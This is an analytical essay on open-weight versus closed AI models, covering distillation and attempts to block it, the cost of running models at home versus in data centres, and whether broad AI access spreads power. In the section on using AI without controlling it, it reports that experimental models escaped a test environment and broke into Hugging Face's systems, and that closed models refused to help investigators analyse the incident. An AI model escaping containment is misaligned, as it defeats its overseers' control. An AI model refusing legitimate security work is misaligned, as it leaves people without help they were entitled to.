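Followers can keep up partly because they can copy ideas. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training computation. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But even a company that understood a rival's new method immediately would have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leaders can copy their followers' published methods too. Epoch AI considers a different method, distillation, the most convincing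 explanation of how developers with little computation might keep up.

### Learning from another company's model

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation, a term from 2015, originally meant training a model to match the probabilities another model assigns to each possible answer. Developers of closed models rarely reveal these probabilities, so distillation now usually relies on the text a model produces. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar text.

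*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reproduces a Reuters review, describes one such project. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it repeatedly.

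Distillation is less effective when the receiving model is much smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The distilled Qwen2.5 32B described earlier came within ten points of that, but smaller versions scored only 49.1 per cent with 7 billion weights and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion. On a mathematics test, even the smallest scored 83.9 per cent, against 97.3 for R1, so distillation can preserve a narrow skill in a model too small to retain broad knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computation a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

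People with direct knowledge disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed some of the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls the effect of distillation oversold and doubts that Chinese laboratories would slow down much without it.

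In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, explains why distillation, or training on another model's answers, may be becoming less important. He says those answers mainly help to start training in a new subject. After that, a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback, and this stage of training has grown. The strongest model's answers aren't always the best ones to train on. Lambert adds that Fable 5 probably came out too late for its answers to have been used in training Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. If he is right, cutting off access to the newest closed models is less likely to stop followers, especially since they can also train on answers from good open-weight models.

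### Attempts to block distillation

American developers have tried to cut off access anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lambert puts the usual data set for this stage of training at around a million prompts, so MiniMax's collection could have made a real difference to a model, while DeepSeek's was probably too small to explain much of its progress.

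A single request made for distillation looks like any other request. Anthropic therefore searches for patterns, such as thousands of variations on one prompt arriving from many accounts that share payment methods. It has also tightened identity checks, begun sharing warning signs with other companies, and started work on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. But these checks are fairly easy to evade. Resellers replace each banned account with a new one, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within a day.

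Governments then took up the dispute. In April a White House memo accused groups based mostly in China of copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September three American security agencies issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies, MeriTalk reported. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is also a "legitimate and useful technique", in a passage Kobie (2026) quotes in *What is AI distillation?*. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

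The developers earn money by selling the same answers their rivals want, so they can protect a model completely only by withholding it or limiting it to a few trusted customers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even this would set followers back only temporarily, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Followers that rely on distillation also have to wait until the leader has a model to copy, so the method can narrow the gap but cannot put them ahead.

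### Whether a few months can be decisive

The strongest objection to this forecast is that the frontier's lead over everyone else could become decisive even if it stayed the same length in months. Mozilla found that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With open models 4.4 months behind, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If AI accelerated research until task length doubled every month, the same lag would let closed models handle tasks 21 times as long. Open-weight models would be more capable than ever, but their owners might be unable to compete with the leader at anything important.

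Pilz and colleagues add that even a small lead can be enough to win contests such as lawsuits and financial trading. Epoch AI thinks AI's help with research could also widen the gap in ability, even if the gap in computation stays the same.

The reply is that followers would accelerate too. Their models are only months behind, and they can use those models for research, as the leaders do. If their lag shrank in proportion to the time it takes for task length to double, closed models would still handle tasks only 1.74 times as long as open models can. The record so far gives this some support. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between releases by the leading closed developers fell from 213 days in the first era to 51 in the third, and open models caught up faster as well. A leader would also need time to turn better software into lasting power, because building factories,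 running laboratory experiments and winning customers take longer than producing new models.

The reply is convincing for the acceleration measured so far. If progress doubled in speed and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open ones, which would be a large commercial advantage but not an insurmountable one. The reply is weaker if the acceleration compounds, because some causes of the lag would not shrink with it. A follower with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, and would still need weeks or months for each large training run. The leader might also keep its best models for its own research instead of releasing them. Rivals could then no longer distil them, and outsiders could not reliably measure its lead.

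## Whether a shared data centre stays cheaper than a machine of one's own

When a model's weights are public, the choice between a data centre and a personal machine depends largely on cost. In the mainframe era, Grosch's law favoured the large machine, because ten times the money bought a hundred times the computing power. AI hardware offers no such discount. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card launched at $1,999, but by November 2026 the cheapest air-cooled versions cost at least three times that, or about $6,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips costs roughly $300,000, or $37,500 per chip, according to aici.pages.dev's *NVIDIA DGX B200*.

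The server chip therefore costs about six times as much as the home card. Under Grosch's law it would be 39 times as powerful, but it reads from memory only 4.5 times as fast and holds 5.6 times as much data. The data centre's advantage comes from how many people can use each chip, not from size.

### One pass through the weights, many users

When a machine serves one person, nearly all of its memory traffic comes from rereading the weights it uses for each token. In an example from *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a chip running a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights reads 140 GB of weights per token and less than 1.4 GB of other data.

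A model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per weight. The RTX 5090 reads 1.79 TB a second, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090*, so it can go through those weights about 120 times a second. Each token takes one pass through the weights, so one user gets at most about 120 tokens a second.

A data centre gets more tokens from each pass by batching, or serving many users' requests together. The chip fetches a block of weights and uses it to work on the next token for every user in the batch before fetching the next block. NVIDIA lists 64 TB a second of memory bandwidth for the eight-chip server. That is 8 TB a second per chip, enough for 533 passes a second. With 64 users in the batch, each chip could produce up to 34,000 tokens a second, about 285 times as many as the home card.

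Sharing a mainframe used up some of its capacity, but batching users' requests together increases the amount of work an AI chip does. A chip serving one person spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, and that time can be used to process other people's requests.

### What lowers the ceilings

The 34,000 figure leaves out the memory that each user needs. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, in what engineers call the key-value cache, and reads them again for each new token. Users share the weights but not the cache. *BOOST* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1 needs about 1 GB of cache per user for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. With the cache included, the ceiling becomes:

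total tokens per second = users × memory speed / (weights + users × cache per user)

If each user of the 30-billion-weight model also needs 1 GB, the server chip reads 79 GB per pass instead of 15, and its ceiling falls from 34,000 to about 6,500 tokens a second. The home card's ceiling falls only from 120 to 112, so the server chip's lead shrinks from 285 times to 58 times.

Adding users doesn't restore it, because each one brings another gigabyte to read. This chip could never exceed 8,000 tokens a second, however large the batch. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in long conversations the cache can outgrow the weights, and then limits speed more than the model's size does. Agents that work through long documents or large programs therefore benefit less from batching than people asking short questions do.

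The chip's arithmetic speed sets another limit. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so 34,000 tokens a second would take about 2 quadrillion operations a second. Lenovo Press lists 2.25 quadrillion for the B200 at 16-bit precision. Even with no cache, a batch much larger than 64 would add little throughput without less precise arithmetic.

Real machines also run slower than their memory allows. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models with 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips serving one user at a time. In the main test, the slowest chip, an L4, reached about 81 per cent of its theoretical speed, while the fastest, an H100, reached only 27 per cent. This is partly because the computer's main processor has to start each small step of the calculation, and a fast chip finishes one step before the next is ready. When Chen removed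 most of that delay, the H100 ran 26 per cent faster and the L4 only 3 per cent.

Software matters just as much to someone running a model at home. Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 16 should make the L4 up to four times as fast. One common method cut the time per token only from 62 milliseconds to 59, while another cut it to 17. The L4 then took only about 50 per cent longer per token than the H100, whose memory is eleven times as fast, although the H100 was still using 16-bit weights. An expensive server chip is poor value for a single user, and a data centre has to keep its batches full to justify buying one.

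### The cost of a million tokens

The table below compares the two machines running the same 30-billion-weight model, each at half its ceiling with the cache included. It assumes that both last four years and that electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour at home and 8.5 cents, an industrial rate, at the data centre. The home card draws 575 watts, and the server draws about 1,790 watts per chip.

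| | Home card, one user, 1 hour a day | Home card, one user, 12 hours a day | Home card, eight agents, 12 hours a day | Server chip, 64 users, 12 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 56 | 56 | 311 | 3,240 |
| Tokens in four years | 0.29 billion | 3.5 billion | 20 billion | 204 billion |
| Purchase cost per million tokens | $20.37 | $1.70 | $0.31 | $0.18 |
| Electricity per million tokens | $0.48 | $0.48 | $0.09 | $0.01 |
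| Total per million tokens | $20.86 | $2.18 | $0.39 | $0.20 |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The exact costs are uncertain, especially for the server, whose price comes from a weak source and has probably risen since. The table also leaves out the data centre's building, cooling and staff, as well as the rest of the home computer and its owner's time. But doubling the server's hardware cost would raise its total to only about $0.38, so the large differences would remain.

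Someone who uses the card for an hour a day pays more than a hundred times the data centre's cost. Idle time accounts for about a factor of ten, and most of the rest comes from batching. A data centre is idle less often because it can serve people with different working hours and time zones.

The third column shows how an owner can get some of the same benefit by running eight agents at once, as a batch, on one person's tasks. The model and the agents' caches fit together in the card's 32 GB of memory. Keeping the agents busy for twelve hours a day brings the cost down to about twice that of the data centre.

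Customers who rent pay the provider's market price, which Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, puts at $0.40 per million tokens for a model about as good as GPT-4. The best models of this size now reach that level. The price averages the tokens a customer sends and receives, so it is only roughly comparable with the cost of running one's own card. A person with one conversation at a time would spend $0.48 per million tokens on electricity alone, so renting is slightly cheaper even if the card was free. With eight busy agents, buying a card costs about the same as renting.

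### Open models that do not fit in a home

The example uses a model that fits on a gaming card, but many of the best open-weight models are far larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits. Hyperstack, which rents out AI hardware, measured the full download at 1,561 GB. Holding it would take 49 RTX 5090s, which would cost about $294,000 at November's prices, draw 28 kilowatts and have almost no memory left for users' caches.

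vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of widely used software for running models, reports that Kimi K3 can "barely fit" on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and needs sixteen B200s. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* squeezes most of the weights to about 2.5 bits, but even that version runs on an eight-chip server. Anyone may download Kimi K3, yet hardly anyone can run it at home.

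Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, it has 896 blocks of weights, known as experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. It uses 104 billion weights per token in all. At 4 bits per weight, a machine serving one person reads 52 GB per token instead of 1.4 TB, so the speed limit is 27 times higher than if the model used every weight. The machine must still hold all the weights in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

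A mixture of experts also makes batching less effective in small groups. If 64 users each need a random choice of experts, a single pass for all of them must read about two-thirds of the experts, or roughly 1 TB. Sixty-four separate machines would read 3.3 TB in total, so sharing reduces the reading by a factor of about 3, not 64. A service with thousands of simultaneous users reads nearly every expert on each pass but divides that reading among all its users. The design therefore suits one person with plenty of memory or a very large service better than a small organisation sharing one server.

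Renting a whole machine doesn't avoid the problem. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour on spot capacity, which is spare hardware the owner can take back. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user on sixteen of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that speed and Hyperstack's price, a lone user would pay about $150 per million tokens.

Speculative decoding helps most on a machine with one user, because it uses arithmetic capacity that would sit idle without batching. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in one pass, keeping the guesses up to the first one it would not have made. This raised Kimi K3's speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. It works better for computer code, with 4.7 tokens accepted per pass, than for creative writing, with 2.6.

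### What people give up by using smaller machines

Mozilla compared the best open-weight models that run on different amounts of hardware. In September 2026, the best model for a single server scored 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 below. The best open-weight model of any size was 3 points behind, so 20 of the 23 points that the owner of one processor gives up are due to the size of the machine, and the other 3 to lack of access to closed models.

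Organisations that can afford the hardware still have trouble using it. Business Standard (2026) reports that in a Mozilla survey, 51 per cent of organisations that adopted open models got them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models.

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
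| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Mozilla blames the difference in production rates on a lack of good tools more than on budgets or the quality of the models. Developers who had stopped using open models mentioned operating problems more often than those who had stayed, but mentioned cost about as often. Large companies were better than small ones at getting closed models into production, but no better with open ones. Even so, cost was the most common complaint overall. Many of these developers probably run open models on rented servers, so the survey doesn't measure how hard it is to run one on a laptop. It does support Grosch and Garfinkel's old point that a machine's price leaves out the work of keeping it running.

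### Reasons to own a machine anyway

Using one's own machine is most attractive when the hardware is already there. Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues are designing a network to share AI work among scattered machines. In *DICOMPUTE* (2026), they give the example of a company server that stands idle overnight and could process a batch of documents. They use invented figures to compare fixed costs with the cost of each request, and expect idle machines to be cheaper at low volumes and well-used central clusters to be cheaper at high ones.

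For an individual the comparison runs the other way, because renting by the token has no fixed cost. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that such services may be the best choice at low volumes. Someone considering a new card can work out the break-even point as follows:

break-even tokens = purchase price / (rental price per token − electricity per token)

A $6,000 card running eight agents at once becomes cheaper than renting at $0.40 per million tokens after about 19 billion tokens, or 13 million a day for four years. Most people will never need that many. If the card was already bought for games, the only added cost is electricity.

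An owner also avoids paying the provider's profit, but this saves relatively little. Novaknown puts OpenAI's gross margin at 39 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, so customers charged only what it cost to serve them would have paid 39 per cent less. Low use and the lack of batching, by contrast, can multiply the cost of owning by a hundred.

Limits on subscriptions give heavy users a stronger reason to own a machine. Priscilla Li's article for Novaknown reports that providers have kept their consumer prices but reduced what customers get. OpenAI's $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan used to include 20 times the allowance of the cheaper Plus plan and now includes 10 times. OpenAI also paused new Pro sign-ups in September 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on Pro because people used it much more than expected. Anthropic added weekly caps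 to its Claude subscriptions in August 2025, and Google introduced five-hour and weekly limits for Gemini in May 2026.

Anthropic said its caps would affect fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers and were aimed at people who ran its coding agent continuously. These are also the people most likely to break even on a machine of their own. But their subscriptions give them frontier models, while a home card would run weaker ones. They can also switch to paying by the token. Li notes that OpenAI halved its per-token prices for two GPT-6 models in October, shortly after reducing the Pro allowance. The tighter usage limits are therefore better evidence about flat monthly fees than about rented AI in general.

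Privacy can matter more than price. Encryption protects a request on its way to the data centre, but the provider's computer normally has to decrypt the request to answer it. Kakkad and colleagues give the example of a hospital that sends identifiable scans only to approved machines and uses cheaper outside capacity for work without patient data. The approved machine could be the hospital's own server, though its administrators could still see the data on it. Law firms and government offices have similar reasons to pay more for a machine the organisation controls, though not necessarily for one per employee.

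A data centre's lower cost is irrelevant to people who have no dependable connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the handset, with no signal. Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, note that a provider's outage stops every customer at once but does not affect local models.

Their claim that local models would save energy is less convincing. By their own figures, a query uses about a fifth as much energy on a data-centre chip shared by 32 users as on an Apple M4 Max. They reach the opposite conclusion because they multiply the data-centre figure by 32, and so compare 32 queries on the shared chip with one on the Apple machine. In the cost example above, the home card serving one person likewise uses about 19 times as much energy per token as the server chip.

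### Data centres are making personal machines dearer

Data centres and personal devices both need memory chips, and in 2026 the big technology firms are spending so much on data centres that too few chips are left for everyone else. Mainframe customers and home users weren't competing for a scarce supply of the same parts when personal computers first spread.

Long-term supply agreements and firm AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for memory and storage chips, according to a December forecast by the market research firm IDC, summarised in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive* (2026). IDC expects shipments of personal computers to fall by 13.9 per cent in 2026 and another 11.2 per cent in 2027, to 227 million, the lowest since 2005. The average price of a computer rose by about 20 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, according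 to IDC figures in 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), a Chinese news report. IDC forecasts that fourth-quarter prices will be 34.8 per cent higher than a year earlier and that prices will rise another 15.7 per cent in 2027.

The memory shortage affects cheap devices most. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. This also affects people who use AI in a data centre, since they need a phone or computer to reach it. But a cheap device with little memory is enough for that, while running a good model locally takes much more memory.

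TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had also risen, by 35 per cent in three months. In the cost example, the rise in the RTX 5090's price from $2,000 to $6,000 adds $13.58 per million tokens for someone who uses it for an hour a day. Tripling the price of the server chip would add only $0.37, because so many users share it. A shortage that raises both prices by the same proportion therefore adds much more to the cost per token for people who own their machines.

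IDC does not expect the memory shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, since new memory factories will probably serve AI and server customers first. The chipmaker Micron has already committed most of its supply for next year, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026). The shortage is evidence against the assumption that AI hardware for the home will become cheaper every year, as personal computers did. It is not evidence that shared data centres will stay cheaper permanently, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories.

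### What could tip the balance

If the RTX 5090 returned to its launch price, the person running eight agents for twelve hours a day would pay about $0.19 per million tokens, slightly less than the data centre's estimated cost. Someone using the card for an hour a day would still pay more than $7 per million. Cheaper hardware could therefore make owning a machine worthwhile for heavy users long before it did for everyone else.

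Higher rental prices would have a similar effect. Novaknown reports that OpenAI lost $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It would have had to charge about 2.6 times as much to cover its costs, assuming it lost no customers. If the market price in the example rose as much, from $0.40 to about $1.05, a $6,000 card would pay for itself with eight agents running for a little under four hours a day. Competition makes such a rise less likely for open-weight models, because a company that hosts somebody else's model has no training costs to recover. However, Mozilla found that DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level in August 2026, the first increase Mozilla recorded for an open model.

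The price of electricity matters mainly to people who already have the hardware. In the example, a single user with a free card would match the $0.40 rental price if power cost 14 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 17.

Li predicts that subscriptions will keep getting worse and that data centres will eventually stand half-empty. Both could happen, but probably not at the same time, since a company with idle chips has a strong reason to cut its prices as long as customers pay more than the electricity costs. An AI slump would also free up memory for personal devices, so renting and owning could become cheaper together. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that analysts do not expect computer sales to recover even if demand for AI cools.

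No ordinary change in prices would be enough for the largest open-weight models. The 49 gaming cards needed to hold Kimi K3 would have to become almost 60 times cheaper to match the price of the $5,000 laptop in Chacon's test.

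## Whether wide access to AI spreads power

Some people want AI on personal machines even where renting is cheaper, because they expect ownership to spread power. George Orwell made a similar argument about weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in the magazine Tribune in October 1945. He thought the press had neglected the most urgent question about the atomic bomb, which was how difficult it was to make.

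### Orwell's rule

Orwell proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. People could make a musket almost anywhere, and Orwell credited it with the success of the American and French revolutions. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but it was cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers and Abyssinians could get it and fight for independence. Later weapons favoured large industrial states, and Orwell counted five countries able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and three in 1945.

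The atomic bomb took an enormous industrial effort to build, so he expected it to continue the trend. Two or three super-states, unable to conquer one another, would rule everyone else in a "peace that is no peace". He thought a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

A frontier model is like a battleship, since only a few organisations can afford to train one. A small open-weight model is more like a breech-loading rifle, because few can make one but anyone with a copy can use it. The largest open-weight models fall in between, because they are free to download but need an expensive server to run.

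The comparison with rifles fails because a state with a million rifles needs a million people willing to carry them, whereas the owner of a large data centre can run many thousands of copies of a model without recruiting anyone. Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon strengthens the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and a stronger AI may be an answer to a weaker one.

### What people expected of personal computers

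Personal computers are a more recent test. According to Windows on Theory, the Californian hobbyists who hoped that small computers would weaken large institutions combined left-wing or anti-establishment politics with a love of technology, and took inspiration from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace". Their hope had reached the trade press by the early 1980s, when the journalist John Markoff predicted in InfoWorld that desktop computers would within a few years be powerful enough to be "an effective equalizer".

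In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1984) used the word "mythinformation" for the belief that computers and wide access to information would automatically produce a better world. He rejected the four assumptions he saw behind this belief: that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that spreading information therefore makes power more equal. More libraries do little for people who cannot read well. A citrus farmer who knows a frost is coming can protect the crop, but someone can understand a political problem perfectly and still be unable to do anything about it.

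Winner's most important point for AI is that power is relative. A computer makes its owner more capable, but corporations, intelligence agencies and armies buy computers too, and have more staff and data to use with them. He compared the enthusiasts to revolutionaries who thought that arming the people would be enough, and noted that the better-equipped side crushed the Paris Commune in 1871. He wrote that owning a personal computer no more makes someone a match for the National Security Agency than flying a hang glider makes them a match for the US Air Force. Studies of computers and social change usually found that powerful groups had adapted the machines to keep control.

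Winner also warned that email, online banking and online shopping would leave records that organisations could combine, and that people might avoid political activity for fear of what the records would show. He reprinted the argument in his book *The Whale and the Reactor*. Norman (2011), in notes on the book published under the same title, found the predictions surprisingly accurate.

Winner's hang glider is a fair comparison when both sides are trying to do the same thing and the side with more resources wins, but not every conflict is like that. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a message so well that an intelligence agency with thousands of times the computing power cannot read it by trying every key, though the agency may still be able to bug the laptop or arrest its owner. Whether personal AI gives someone power therefore depends on what they want to do with it and whether an opponent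 can defeat them just by running more AI.

### Using AI without controlling it

More than a billion people use AI, but most use it through a service whose provider sets the rules and can read their requests. Those rules can make a model refuse people who have good reasons for asking.

The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) describes a case in which users had access to closed models but no control over them. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyse the records because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as hacking. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

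The same article cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88 per cent of the AI requests that American businesses send from software in regular use. Even with equal shares, the three would produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 2,580, which counts as highly concentrated and is more than twice the figure from OpenRouter's data.

Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the article, works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models that would benefit if businesses worried about depending on closed ones. The estimate comes from a 2025 report, so it predates the strongest open models. It also counts only requests to outside providers, so it leaves out models that companies run on their own servers. The estimate is reasonable evidence that most American businesses that rent AI rely on very few suppliers, but it does not measure those suppliers' share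 of all AI use.

### Who got the newest models in 2026

In 2026 some of the strongest models were not available to everyone who could pay. In April Anthropic initially offered Mythos, a model especially good at finding software flaws, only to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI formed a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. In this kind of release, known as gated access, a developer or a government approves each user. It gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can find them with the same model, but it also gives the chosen companies a tool that their competitors lack.

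The US government became involved in June, when President Trump signed an order establishing a voluntary system in which officials could examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline worldwide, according to Fortune (2026).

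Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement, saying it should not become "the long-term default". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, doubts that OpenAI agreed voluntarily, since the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

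The public lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks and waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models around the end of June, after the company agreed to add safeguards against the misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. By 8 July, the government had also cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The restrictions were brief, but customers had learned that a government could cut them off from a model within days of its launch. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out that this gave foreign governments and companies a reason not to build on American AI.

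In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use new frontier models (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said that Gold Eagle, a new government programme for fixing software flaws, would put the White House in charge of choosing the companies. Future releases through Glasswing and Daybreak would also need government approval for each partner. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies decide their timing and scope.

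The government's actions in June are well documented and show that it can block a model. The claim that it now routinely chooses the customers is less certain, because it depends on anonymous sources and the official account contradicts it.

More information about the rules would help, but the administration has kept them private. In August it agreed on a voluntary review framework with leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it used or which "trusted partners" would get early access. The plan exempted lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished, and The Information's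 *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described companies competing to join a partner programme that outsiders did not understand.

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the framework secret helps large companies, which had read the rules, and hurts open-source developers, most of whom had not. In the most recent step, on 3 December, the leaders of the administration's AI task force and of the AI companies set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord. One requires the companies to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

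Gated access most affects people who rely on American closed models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July, little more than a week after the government cleared GPT-5.6. CNBC judged that Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, and American officials had no way to withdraw it.

### The case for owning AI

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, thinks that people who oppose authoritarian governments need AI they can use without any company seeing what they do with it. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in November 2026, he imagines a dissident planning a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, her requests go to a company, where a government can demand them and a spy or dishonest employee can steal them. Requests to a model running on her own laptop never leave it. Closed services also usually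 require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under such governments do not have.

Over the past year, Gladstein's group has helped dozens of activists use AI assistants to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet. These examples show that AI lets small groups do work that used to require a larger staff, but not how much of the benefit came from models running on the activists' own machines. Gladstein admits that local AI is at an early stage. The models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need.

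A government that blocks news sites can also block Hugging Face, so he overstates the case when he says that nobody can stop people from downloading a model. But someone who already has a small model can pass it on by memory stick. Running the model locally does not protect the dissident if the police seize her laptop or have already put spyware on it, but it removes one way of finding her, which can matter more to someone in danger than having the best model.

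Winner's objection is weaker here because the dissident is not trying to process more information than the state. She needs a plan, some leaflets and a few hours of secrecy, and the government's extra computing power does not take those away. It does help the government with other tasks, such as watching streets and searching intercepted messages. Personal AI could therefore make her more effective while the state's AI makes protest more dangerous overall.

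Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, argues on the blog Windows on Theory that no single government, company or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. He credits the survival of American democracy to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents, and he thinks a well-behaved model likewise can't replace democratic decisions. He also doubts that a government or company that took central control of AI would later give it up, since violent revolutions have often produced authoritarian regimes.

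Checks and balances require courts, legislatures, newspapers and rival companies to have capable AI that the people they are checking cannot watch or switch off, but they don't require everyone to own an AI. A newspaper investigating an AI company, for example, has good reason not to send its notes to that company's model. A large open-weight model on a shared server could meet this need better than models on each reporter's laptop, and at a lower cost per request if enough people used it.

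### Who keeps local AI running

People who run models on their own machines still depend on others for software, chips and new models. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers and underlies popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models without expensive graphics cards. The study examined 7,681 changes accepted into the project by March 2026, recorded which part of the program each affected, and identified the contributors' employers where possible.

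Individuals made about 65 per cent of the changes to the program in the earliest months but only about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. Chip makers contributed heavily, mostly to make it work well on their own products. Nvidia's engineers also made about half of the recent changes to its support for Vulkan, an open standard meant to work with any maker's graphics chips. One of their additions works only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers' chips could follow.

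The developers of the models did much less. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 families of models with at least five changes each. The typical developer made none of these changes, and developers made only 6.7 per cent of them overall. A company can therefore publish a model's weights and leave a small group of maintainers to make the model usable on other people's computers.

In February 2026 Gerganov and his core team joined Hugging Face. The company already hosted the models that people download and had helped write the software that converts them for llama.cpp. Lee and colleagues attribute some of Hugging Face's influence to its neutrality. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD had invested in it, and it reportedly refused a $500 million offer from Nvidia so that no single investor would dominate.

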